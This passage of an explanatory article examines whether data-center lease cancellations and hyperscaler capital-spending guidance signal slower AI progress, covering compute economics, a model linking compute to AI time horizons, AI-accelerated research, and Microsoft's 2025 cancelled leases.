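# Data-center lease cancellations and AI capital-spending guidance as signs of an AI slowdown

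## What AI companies spend on computing and why forecasters watch it

AI companies develop and run their systems on specialized chips, which they keep in data centers, large buildings with heavy-duty power and cooling. The chips and buildings cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and a handful of very large firms pay most of that, increasingly with borrowed money. AI forecasters watch this spending because many forecasts of very capable AI within a few years depend on computing capacity continuing to grow fast. If a big company cancels data-center leases or lowers its spending forecast, that may be a reason to expect slower progress, depending on why the company did it. Outsiders usually have to guess the reason.

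### What the computing is for

AI developers need computing power, or "compute", for training and for inference. In training, a model learns patterns from a vast body of data. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that training a recent leading model takes around 10^26 calculations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, that would take about 400 million years. Developers use many times as much compute on experiments, failed approaches and models they never release as on the final training run.

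Inference means running a finished model to answer a request. A single answer takes roughly 100 trillion calculations, about a trillionth of what training took. But ChatGPT alone had around a billion weekly users in June 2026, and AI agents, which work through longer tasks on their own, use substantially more computing per request than a chatbot. Training and inference can often run on the same chips, so a developer short of capacity may have to choose between serving current customers and developing its next model.

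Data centers are usually measured by the electrical power they can draw, because power limits how many chips a site can run. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. One standard rack from the chip designer Nvidia holds 72 AI chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI. A gigawatt can therefore power somewhat fewer than 10,000 such racks. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs about a gigawatt, roughly what the city of Seattle uses. Epoch AI puts the site's cost at $32 billion and its construction time at around two years.

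Two news reports of "500 megawatts" can refer to noticeably different numbers of chips. Some megawatt figures include only IT power, which Epoch AI (2026) defines as the capacity that the computing hardware needs. Cooling and other overhead add another 20 to 50%, by Epoch AI's estimate, and average consumption is only 60 to 80% of capacity.

### Who pays

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Guidance is a company's public forecast of its future results or spending. The biggest spenders on AI are the hyperscalers, the cloud and internet companies that build data centers at vast scale. The main ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, the parent of Google. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) totals their capex guidance for 2026 at $720–740 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the largest hyperscalers,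 including Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of compute at the end of 2025, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion for July–September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Adding the developers' spending to the hyperscalers' capex would count some capacity twice, because when Microsoft buys chips and rents them to OpenAI, Microsoft records capex and OpenAI records a running cost for the same chips.

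Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale, whose main business is renting out AI chips. They serve AI developers and also hyperscalers that are short of capacity. Meta, for instance, has a large contract with CoreWeave. Landlords put up a building, connect it to power and lease it to a tenant who brings the chips.

Lenders help finance all of these, and their role is growing. The big technology firms used to pay for most of their investment with cash from their operations. They have outgrown that source and turned to debt, according to *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). By June 2026 the combined capex of the five largest hyperscalers was on course to overtake their operating cash flow within months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Some of the debt is ordinary bonds, of which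 hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion in 2025. Some is private credit, meaning loans that investment funds negotiate directly with a borrower. The BIS bulletin puts outstanding private credit to AI-related companies at over $200 billion.

BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes a financing arrangement in which a hyperscaler and its partners set up a separate company to build or buy a data center. The hyperscaler usually takes a minority stake and signs a long lease. Private lenders supply the debt, and the lease payments service it. Most of the debt stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet, and the hyperscaler pays rent over many years instead of spending the capex at the start. It could therefore report lower capex and still end up with just as many chips.

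### Three ways to get capacity

A company that wants more compute can build a data center, lease a building and fill it with its own chips, or rent chips that someone else is already running. Building takes the longest. Epoch AI estimates one to two years for a data center costing a few billion dollars and two to three years for a very large one. Buying chips takes about half a year, so a company that leases a finished building with power can add compute much sooner than one that builds.

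Renting chips that are already running has traditionally involved almost no wait, but that estimate is for purchases below about $30 million. The leading developers now rent far more. The agreements that Anthropic signed with Amazon and Google in April 2026 cover several gigawatts of capacity, to be delivered over a number of years. A contract of that size is largely for chips that the provider has yet to install.

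How a data center's cost is divided also affects what a cancelled lease means. By a common rule of thumb, which Aldasoro and his co-authors use, the building accounts for a quarter of the spending and the equipment inside for three quarters. A company that cancels a lease before installing anything has given up the cheaper part and may still buy the chips and put them somewhere else. But a site with a power connection can be hard to replace.

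### From expected demand to ability

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as probabilities by date. A recent example is *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

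Compute is one of the main inputs to progress in such forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes the group's forecasting model, calls compute the most notable input and warns that its growth could soon slow as companies run up against limits on chip production, investment or energy. For now, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate.

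AI companies plan their spending based on the demand they expect, then sign contracts, get chips running, and use them to train and run AI models. This eventually leads to more capable AI. Each step takes time, and plans can change at any step.

A company has to guess how much computing its customers will pay for a year or more from now, and commit money before it knows. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), a developer that buys too much capacity cuts into its profit margins, while one that buys too little cannot meet demand and loses customers to rivals. The company bases its spending plan on this guess and makes part of the plan public as guidance.

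Contracts make the plan harder to reverse. A data-center lease often begins with a statement of qualifications (SOQ), a document that usually leads to a signed lease. The signed lease is called a pre-commencement lease until its term begins, usually once the site is ready. Companies also make purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy equipment, energy or capacity in the future. These can be much larger than a year's capex. Alphabet reported $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, along with $152 billion of pre-commencement leases and other obligations.

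A delivered chip can't be used until it is installed and switched on. Epoch AI counts AI compute in units of the H100, an older Nvidia chip, and estimates that the industry had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running at that point if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

The owners and renters of working chips then divide them between training, inference and other business, such as choosing which posts to show on Instagram. The five AI developers with the most resources probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. For a few years, these developers could therefore keep expanding their compute quickly by taking a larger share, even if the total grew more slowly.

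Timelines depend most on the last step, from compute to ability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a simple model of this step, in which the growth rate of an AI system's time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate.

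Companies then revise their estimates of demand based on whether customers pay for the new models, and the chain starts again. Epoch AI's analysis of lead times is based on this loop. Investors facing huge costs and uncertain returns will tend to expand in stages, checking the results of each before paying for the next. Bigger projects take longer to build, so the results come later and growth slows, even if nobody has lost confidence in AI.

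Companies lower their guidance or cancel signed or nearly signed leases early in the process of adding computing capacity. That makes both useful as warnings, but it also leaves time for the company to change its mind or for another company to take over the site. The large data centers opening now mostly result from decisions made a year or more ago, and a cancellation today would likewise take a year or more to affect what AI can do, if it ever did.

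### Why planned spending falls or slips

A company might spend less than it planned, or spend later, for five main reasons: weak demand, blocked supply, costly credit, greater efficiency and deliberate restraint. These can look identical in a headline, but they have different implications for timelines.

In a demand-led pullback, a company cuts planned capacity because it expects to need less. This is the strongest reason to lengthen a timeline, because it also removes the motive for later investment and may mean that AI is less useful than forecasters thought.

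A supply-led delay occurs when AI companies have customers and money but cannot get the power, permits, parts or construction they need. Ostrovsky reports that connections to the electricity grid have been a bottleneck for AI companies, many of which now generate power on site, typically with natural gas. Such a delay postpones progress by roughly as long as the shortage lasts, and is weak evidence about whether AI is worth building.

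Expensive credit stops projects that would have found customers, and it affects companies that depend on borrowing before it affects rich ones. The effect on AI timelines depends on whether a richer company takes over the abandoned capacity. The leading developers are also exposed, because they plan projects that cost far more than they earn, but Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from a study of Anthropic that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. A credit problem can also reflect a demand problem, since lenders who begin to doubt that AI companies will meet their earnings targets will charge more or stop lending.

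A company that gets the same ability from fewer chips can spend less without slowing down, so lower spending is not always a sign of a slowdown. According to Ostrovsky, larger models and the extra demand they attract have so far added more to spending than efficiency has saved.

If companies choose to slow AI development or governments force them to, AI is delayed for as long as the restraint lasts, but the delay is not evidence that the technology has stalled. Forecasters often leave this possibility out of their forecasts. Lifland and his co-authors, for example, assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in their 2027 forecast.

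These causes are hard to tell apart in practice. When analysts reported that Microsoft had dropped some data-center leases, Data Center Frontier's *Does It Matter If Microsoft Is Cancelling AI Data Center Leases?* listed four possible explanations: Microsoft had overestimated demand, power and buildings were late, OpenAI was moving work to another provider, or Microsoft preferred to own its buildings rather than lease them. Only the first would have meant that overall demand for AI computing was lower than Microsoft had expected.

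## How slower spending would delay AI progress

When a cancelled lease does mean fewer chips, a forecaster still needs a way to estimate the resulting delay. Whitfill and colleagues offer an explicit method. They derive their central result, that the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, from a few assumptions. Under those assumptions, OpenAI's own spending plans would delay some milestones by years. Events in 2026 have already cast doubt on at least one of the assumptions.

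The time-horizon figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then runs AI agents on the same ones. For each AI system, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can check. The human times are roughly those of a new contractor who doesn't know the project. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can do a day's work in any job.

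### The model and its formula

Whitfill and his co-authors start from two trends between 2019 and 2025. The 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months, and R&D compute, which developers use for training and experiments but not for serving customers, grew at a steady exponential rate. Two steady trends can coincide by chance, so the researchers needed a reason to think that one drives the other.

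They use two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

If A doubles, each calculation does the work that two did before. The second equation is a standard one from the economics of innovation, and it sets how fast algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better. Because β is above zero, a fixed amount of experimental compute produces smaller and smaller percentage gains, so a developer has to keep adding compute to keep algorithms improving at a constant percentage rate. The growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E after a transition with a half-life of some months.

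So compute enters twice, once directly through training and once through the experiments that improve algorithms. Two more assumptions complete the argument. Training and experimental compute have to grow at about the same rate. And F has to be a power law, meaning that each doubling of A × C multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The two steady trends imply that F behaved this way up to 2025, and the forecast needs it to go on doing so. The growth rate of the time horizon is then a constant times the growth rate of R&D compute, which is the paper's Proposition 1. Past data supply the constant:

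future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

Suppose the horizon has been doubling every six months while compute quadrupled every year. If the growth rate of compute halves, so that compute only doubles each year, the horizon's doubling time becomes twelve months. A horizon four times as long as today's then arrives in two years instead of one. Compute would still be growing quickly, and spending could be at a record.

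The formula applies to changes in the growth rate of compute, but a single cancelled project usually changes the level instead. A developer that permanently has 10% less R&D compute than it planned, but still quadruples it every year, reaches each level of compute about four weeks late. Under the model, it also reaches each time horizon about four weeks late. The delay keeps getting longer only if the growth rate falls and stays lower.

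The paper tests the power law on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes that share the same algorithms, so they differ mainly in compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon across 30 data points, and 95% after an adjustment for how well each model balanced its size against its training data. With that slope, ten times the training compute makes the horizon a little under three times as long. The test is fairly weak because most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models. The paper describes the result as broadly consistent with its theory but not decisive.

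### The delays under OpenAI's own projections

The forecast is based only on OpenAI, the developer with the fullest record of both compute and time horizons. Its estimates of OpenAI's R&D compute spending for 2018–2025 come from the company's nonprofit tax filings and Epoch AI's data. Converting that spending into a number of calculations took some guesswork about which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how heavily it used them.

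For future compute spending, they used OpenAI's own projection up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that, and that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep rising at its historical rate. On this path, compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and then slows.

AI would have reached a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2029 if the old compute trend had continued, but would reach it in 2033 on OpenAI's projected path. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability would be delayed by two years, and a one-month horizon at 80% by seven. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so it has further to grow when progress slows.

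These delays are sensitive to the shape of F. If extra compute brings diminishing returns, as the flattening at the top of the data suggests it might, the delay to the one-week horizon rises from two years to seven. A curved F fits the 30 data points only slightly better than a straight one, so neither number is precise.

Leaving out human researchers matters much less. If the model includes them and OpenAI's staff keeps growing by 60% a year, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

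### Whether better algorithms need more compute

A spending slowdown would delay AI progress much less if researchers could keep finding better algorithms with a fixed stock of chips. The strongest evidence that they couldn't comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra compute it then needed to perform as well as before. Together, the improvements they tested this way accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

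Most of the rest came from changes whose benefit grows with scale. The largest was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that this switch and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

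This also supports the link between compute and progress, but for a different reason. In Whitfill's model, developers need compute to discover better algorithms. Gundlach's evidence suggests they also need more and more compute to benefit from the algorithms they already have. But the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the 88% figure depends on extrapolating to much larger models. It also covers only pre-training, the first stage of making a model, and only up to 2023.

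OpenAI's use of compute also suggests that the company thought its researchers needed large experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to final training runs and 90% went to experiments.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Whitfill and his co-authors state that their assumptions rule out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress sustains itself without additional chips. Experiments are the only input in their second equation, so adding a million AI researchers would make no difference.

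How much slower spending would delay AI progress depends on how well research labor can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this from data on AI developers and gets opposite answers from two models. In the first, labor and compute substitute for each other easily. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, labor can hardly replace compute at all. The data can't yet show which model is right.

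Cunningham and colleagues ask a related question: how strong would the feedback from AI to AI research have to be before progress could accelerate without more chips or people? They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, meaning how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster, which they put at about 1;
- how much research effort rises when AI gets more capable;
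- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve, which they put at about 6.5.

Progress sustains itself if the product is above 1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, this requires each additional point to raise research productivity by more than 15%. A rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.6.

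With a product of 0.6, progress still depends on growth in compute. In a model of this kind with constant returns, feedback below the threshold of 1 makes progress faster for any given growth in compute, but the pace eventually settles in proportion to how fast the inputs grow. If compute and staff both grew half as fast, progress would eventually be half as fast too. This proportionality fails only when the product passes 1, and Cunningham and his co-authors think the product has been rising.

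Later evidence suggests that the feedback is now considerable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's internal data. As Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from going further. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of bottlenecks.

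OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments with the help of AI agents. But it warns that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't speed up as much as coding and experimentation have.

AI agents that do research also need chips. Cunningham and his co-authors quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Those agents now compete with experiments and training runs for the same hardware, so a shortage of compute would hold them back as well. They change how much a developer can get out of a fixed stock of chips, and therefore how long it could keep improving its models if new chips stopped coming.

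### The forecast against late-2026 measurements

In early 2026, time horizons were ahead of the 2019–2025 trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that this trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours by February, though with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task set had too few long tasks, and METR labeled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

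In November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on The Information's reporting, says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete (their horizon) is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, the best model's horizon would have grown from about five hours in late 2025 to forty hours only in the late summer of 2027.

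The new figures do not test the paper's main claim, because the projected slowdown starts around 2028 and forecasts with and without it look much alike in 2026. They do raise a problem for the constant in the formula. OpenAI's compute and the time horizon of its models used to grow at almost the same rate, a bit more than tripling each year. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold each year, so R&D compute would have had to grow tenfold a year to keep the old ratio. OpenAI's total compute only about tripled in 2025. Something else is contributing, and AI's help with research is an obvious candidate. A forecaster who applies the 2018–2025 ratio today will probably underestimate the progress from a given amount of compute.

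The faster pace also shortens the delays. A one-month horizon is about two doublings beyond a one-week horizon. At the current pace, those doublings take a little over seven months, so the one-month horizon would arrive in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. If the growth rate of compute halved immediately and the horizon's growth halved with it, the same step would take about fifteen months, a delay of seven or eight months compared with the four years the paper found.

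There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the new pace. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Because some of the growth before 2025 was easier in this way, the old ratio may overstate how much compute can help with longer tasks. This points in the opposite direction from the 2026 acceleration.

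The length of the delay also depends on which tasks are counted. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google released about their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If AI is that much further from handling messy real work reliably, more of the remaining progress lies after 2028, and a slowdown in compute would delay it by more. The seven-month figure is for tidy software tasks at a 50% success rate. The paper's multi-year delays are easier to believe for dependable work inside a company.

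### From a spending decision to a trained model

Whitfill and his co-authors assume for simplicity that new compute affects AI immediately, but acknowledge that the effect takes time. Epoch AI's lead times for chips and buildings give an idea of how long.

If a company decided in December 2026 to buy fewer chips, the shortfall would begin nine to twelve months later, between about September and December 2027. If it cancelled a very large data center before construction began, it would lose capacity that was due between late 2028 and late 2029. If it gave up a finished building with power, the loss would have an effect within about a year. In every case, the effect on released models would come later still, because developers need time to run experiments, train a model and release it. Such a cut therefore has little bearing on what Lifland and his co-authors expect for 2027.

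Because of the same lag, a company that cuts spending and regrets it a year later can't recover the lost capacity quickly unless it finds running chips to rent or an empty building to lease. Spending news is therefore a weak guide to AI progress over the next year and a better guide to the two or three years after that.

### How much of the capacity goes to research

The formula uses only R&D compute, while capital spending pays for all compute. R&D compute is total compute multiplied by the share used for research, and the total and the share can move in opposite directions. If a developer's total compute doubles in a year while the research share rises from 40% to 60%, its R&D compute triples. If the total triples while the share falls from 60% to 40%, R&D compute only doubles, so the developer that expanded faster makes less progress. A rising research share can hide a slowdown for a year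 or two, but not for much longer, because it can't exceed 100%.

Outsiders can rarely see this share. Cunningham and his co-authors found almost no data even on how much developers spend running AI agents for their own research, and they ask companies to publish it. Capital-spending figures don't show how a company divides its chips.

A developer can also protect its next big model by cutting experiments instead. If final training runs take only a tenth of R&D compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, a company that loses a fifth of its capacity can still train the model at full size. Observers would see no effect at first, but the company's algorithms would later improve more slowly because it ran fewer experiments.

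The effect of a spending cut on research also depends on the reason for the cut. If a data center is late while demand is strong, the developer may move chips from research to paying users. Weak demand instead frees chips that would have served customers, and the developer can use them for research. Disappointing sales could therefore raise R&D compute for a while, even as the developer cancels leases. The increase would not last, because developers buy their next chips with revenue and with money from investors who hope for future revenue.

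## Microsoft's cancelled leases of 2025

In February 2025 the brokerage TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for data-center capacity in the United States. Some investors took this as a sign that the AI industry was building more than it needed. By November, Microsoft was so short of capacity that it was renting chips from neoclouds. TD Cowen had described Microsoft's retreat fairly accurately, and the mistake was mostly in what people concluded from it. Part of the confusion came from the word "cancelled", which can mean anything from dropping a negotiation to breaking a contract.

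### How a data-center lease comes about

A company that wants to lease a data center usually starts with a letter of intent, which outlines the deal it hopes to reach with the landlord. These letters are generally not binding, so a company that lets one expire owes the landlord little or nothing. It does lose its claim on the site, which matters if power is scarce nearby.

An SOQ is a stronger commitment that sets out the terms of a lease but is not a lease. TD Cowen's analysts found that nearly every SOQ leads to a signed lease and that landlords take it as the signal to start building, according to Network World's *Questions arise about reasons why Microsoft has cancelled data center lease plans*. If the tenant then backs out, the landlord has a building under way and no customer for it. The main harm to the tenant is probably to its reputation, since landlords may be slower to build for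 it on the basis of an SOQ next time.

A signed lease is binding, but the landlord normally promises to have the building ready, with power, by a certain date, and the tenant may be able to leave if the landlord misses that date. Otherwise the tenant has to pay to end the lease or find another company to take it over.

A lease commences when the tenant gets the right to use the building, as BTW Media explains, and rent usually starts around then. Ending the lease is most expensive after that. Microsoft has leases with up to 20 years left, although some allow it to terminate within a year.

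A company that gives up 500 megawatts of signed leases is more likely to have changed its plans than one that drops 500 megawatts of letters of intent. Dropping letters of intent costs almost nothing, and the company may just have found a better site.

### What TD Cowen reported

TD Cowen reported in a note of February 21, 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled US leases totaling "a couple of hundred megawatts" with at least two private operators. It also reported that Microsoft was turning fewer statements of qualifications (SOQs) into leases and had moved a considerable part of its planned international spending to the United States. Shares in Schneider Electric and Siemens Energy, two European suppliers of electrical equipment, fell on the news (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025, *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*).

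The analysts also drew on their earlier research, which Gizmodo's *Analysts Notice Microsoft Quietly Cancelling Data Center Leases* quotes. They had found that Microsoft let letters of intent for more than a gigawatt expire, left several negotiations over sites of 100 megawatts or more, and gave up at least five parcels of land. Microsoft had signed leases for only the couple of hundred megawatts, so most of the capacity in the note was at a stage where withdrawing is cheap.

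The cancelled leases were a small part of what Microsoft had under contract. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin, 2025) that Microsoft had about 5 gigawatts of binding leases due to start between 2025 and 2028. By that estimate, the cancellations equaled about 4% of the binding leases. Data Center Frontier put them at less than 2% of all Microsoft's leased power, an estimated 20 gigawatts.

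TD Cowen's next big note, on March 26, gave a much larger figure, saying that Microsoft had walked away from more than 2 gigawatts in the US and Europe over six months. Keegan's *Microsoft cancels 2 gigawatts' worth of data centers, analysts say* quotes the note as saying that this capacity "was in process to be leased". The analysts separately listed the existing leases that Microsoft had cancelled or deferred in the previous month. Many readers would have missed the distinction, because headlines such as Keegan's described unfinished negotiations as cancelled data centers.

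A month later, Patel and colleagues complained that the 2-gigawatt figure covered only non-binding letters of intent and left out the 5 gigawatts that Microsoft was still committed to lease. But by their count, Microsoft had dropped far more than 2 gigawatts of non-binding deals and had completely stopped signing new leases.

### Channel checks

TD Cowen based its notes on channel checks, in which an analyst asks a company's suppliers what the company is ordering, postponing or cancelling. For data centers, those suppliers include landlords, builders and equipment makers. Channel checks can reveal a change of plan long before the company announces it, but the findings can take a while to reach the public. SemiAnalysis told its clients about abandoned leases on December 17, 2024, two months before TD Cowen's note made headlines.

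Landlords often don't know why a tenant has left. In their February note, TD Cowen's analysts wrote that they had less detail on Microsoft's reasons than they would have liked, and that they couldn't yet tell whether Microsoft had dropped the SOQs or only delayed them. They called oversupply their own interpretation and "subject to change", as DCD reported, but most headlines left out these caveats.

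Channel checks can also count the same capacity more than once. Suppose a company needs 100 megawatts, negotiates for the full amount with three landlords at once, and signs with one. An analyst who calls all three will hear about 200 megawatts of lost deals, although the company is leasing exactly what it planned to. Microsoft was talking to virtually every landlord in mid-2024, according to Patel and his co-authors, so it may never have expected to use some of the 2 gigawatts.

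Landlords also don't know what a company is building on its own land or renting from neoclouds, so a company could give up leases and still be expanding. In Microsoft's case, landlords couldn't see how far the company was pulling back. Patel and his co-authors, who also examined photographs of construction sites, estimated that Microsoft had frozen 1.5 gigawatts of its own projects due to open in 2025 and 2026. These projects would have come online sooner than most of the leased capacity it was giving up, so the freeze mattered more in the short run. SemiAnalysis sells this kind of tracking data to investors, and outsiders can't easily check its totals.

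### Why Microsoft pulled back

TD Cowen first said the cancellations might mean that Microsoft had more capacity than it needed. Three days later it emphasized Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but in January 2025 the companies replaced that arrangement with a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI take new work elsewhere if Microsoft declined to host it. That month OpenAI also announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-center program whose backers included Oracle and the investment group SoftBank.

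In its March note, TD Cowen combined the two explanations. The analysts wrote that Microsoft had pulled back largely because it had decided not to support additional OpenAI training, in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Microsoft's 'fraying relationship' with OpenAI blamed for datacentre expansion plan rollback*. They also still believed Microsoft had too much capacity "relative to the current demand forecast". Both can be true, because if Microsoft had reserved sites for OpenAI and OpenAI then took its work to Oracle, Microsoft would have spare sites even though OpenAI needed as much computing as before. Some of those sites would be hard to reuse, because ordinary cloud customers often need data centers in particular places.

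In its follow-up note of February 24, TD Cowen also assessed total demand, which matters more to an AI forecast. It judged the shift from Microsoft to Oracle to be "net neutral" for the companies that lease out data centers. Demand from Meta, Google and the Oracle–SoftBank partnership had grown over the previous year, and Amazon's was steady. TD Cowen's analysts therefore did not see a slump in the market as a whole, although their work is the best-known evidence cited for one.

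Other observers thought Microsoft was redirecting its spending. John Annand of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group suggested that Microsoft might be using landlords' delays as an opportunity to build its own data centers, after several years of leasing more than it owned. The freeze in Microsoft's own construction counts against this, because a company replacing leased buildings with its own would have been speeding up its projects.

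Late sites may explain some of the cancellations. In another note, which TipRanks summarized, TD Cowen tied them to delays in power and construction, and added that Microsoft was still looking for space in some of its existing markets. But a tenant that no longer wants a building can also use a delay as a pretext to leave. Broadband Breakfast's *Microsoft Scraps Multiple Data Center Leases* (2025) reports that Microsoft cited power and building delays when it left the leases, and that TD Cowen pointed out Meta had done the same when it cut its plans in 2022. Delays also can't explain the freeze on Microsoft's own sites, many of which already had power and permits, according to SemiAnalysis.

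Jordan Klein, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, saw nothing unusual in the cancellations. Klein wrote that a company spending $80 billion a year was bound to move in and out of leases, and that many of these had never been signed. That was a reasonable explanation for cancelling a couple of hundred megawatts of capacity, but it fits much less well with a company that had stopped signing leases altogether.

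### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft declined to discuss the February note. It told reporters that it might "strategically pace or adjust" its infrastructure in some areas, but that its plan to spend over $80 billion in the fiscal year ending June 2025 was on track. DCD noted that Microsoft gave Bloomberg an identical statement in March.

The spending plan held. Microsoft paid $64.6 billion in cash for property and equipment that year, according to *Microsoft FY2025 Earnings* (2026). It also took on $20.5 billion of assets through finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases and that Microsoft counts in its capex. The two total about $85 billion.

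But the reply didn't contradict TD Cowen. By February, Microsoft had less than five months of its fiscal year left, and most of that year's money was going to buildings and equipment it had chosen earlier. SemiAnalysis estimated that the leases Microsoft was giving up would mainly have added capacity from 2027 on. Microsoft could therefore spend a record amount in 2025 while planning a smaller expansion for later. Telecom Review Americas noted that its executives had already told investors to expect spending to grow more slowly the following year, with more of the money going to servers and less to new construction.

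### Who took over the sites

TD Cowen also reported in its March note that rivals were taking the capacity Microsoft no longer wanted, but news reports differ on where. According to DCD, Google and Meta were both taking over capacity in Europe. Computer Weekly quotes a sentence from the note that places Google in international markets and Meta in the United States. Babu and Lamba (2025) report the same division in the Reuters story *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*, so DCD probably misread the note.

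*Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) reports that Oracle, Meta, CoreWeave, Google, Amazon and others took the sites Microsoft had given up in places including Phoenix, Chicago, the UK, the Nordic countries, Japan and India. So the AI industry as a whole lost little capacity from the abandoned leases.

At its own paused projects, however, Microsoft kept the land and the power it had secured, so no rival could finish the buildings. By Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's racks, 1.5 gigawatts could run up to about a million chips. Those chips could still go to other companies with space for them, so the delay to the industry was probably smaller than 1.5 gigawatts suggests.

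### The pauses of April 2025

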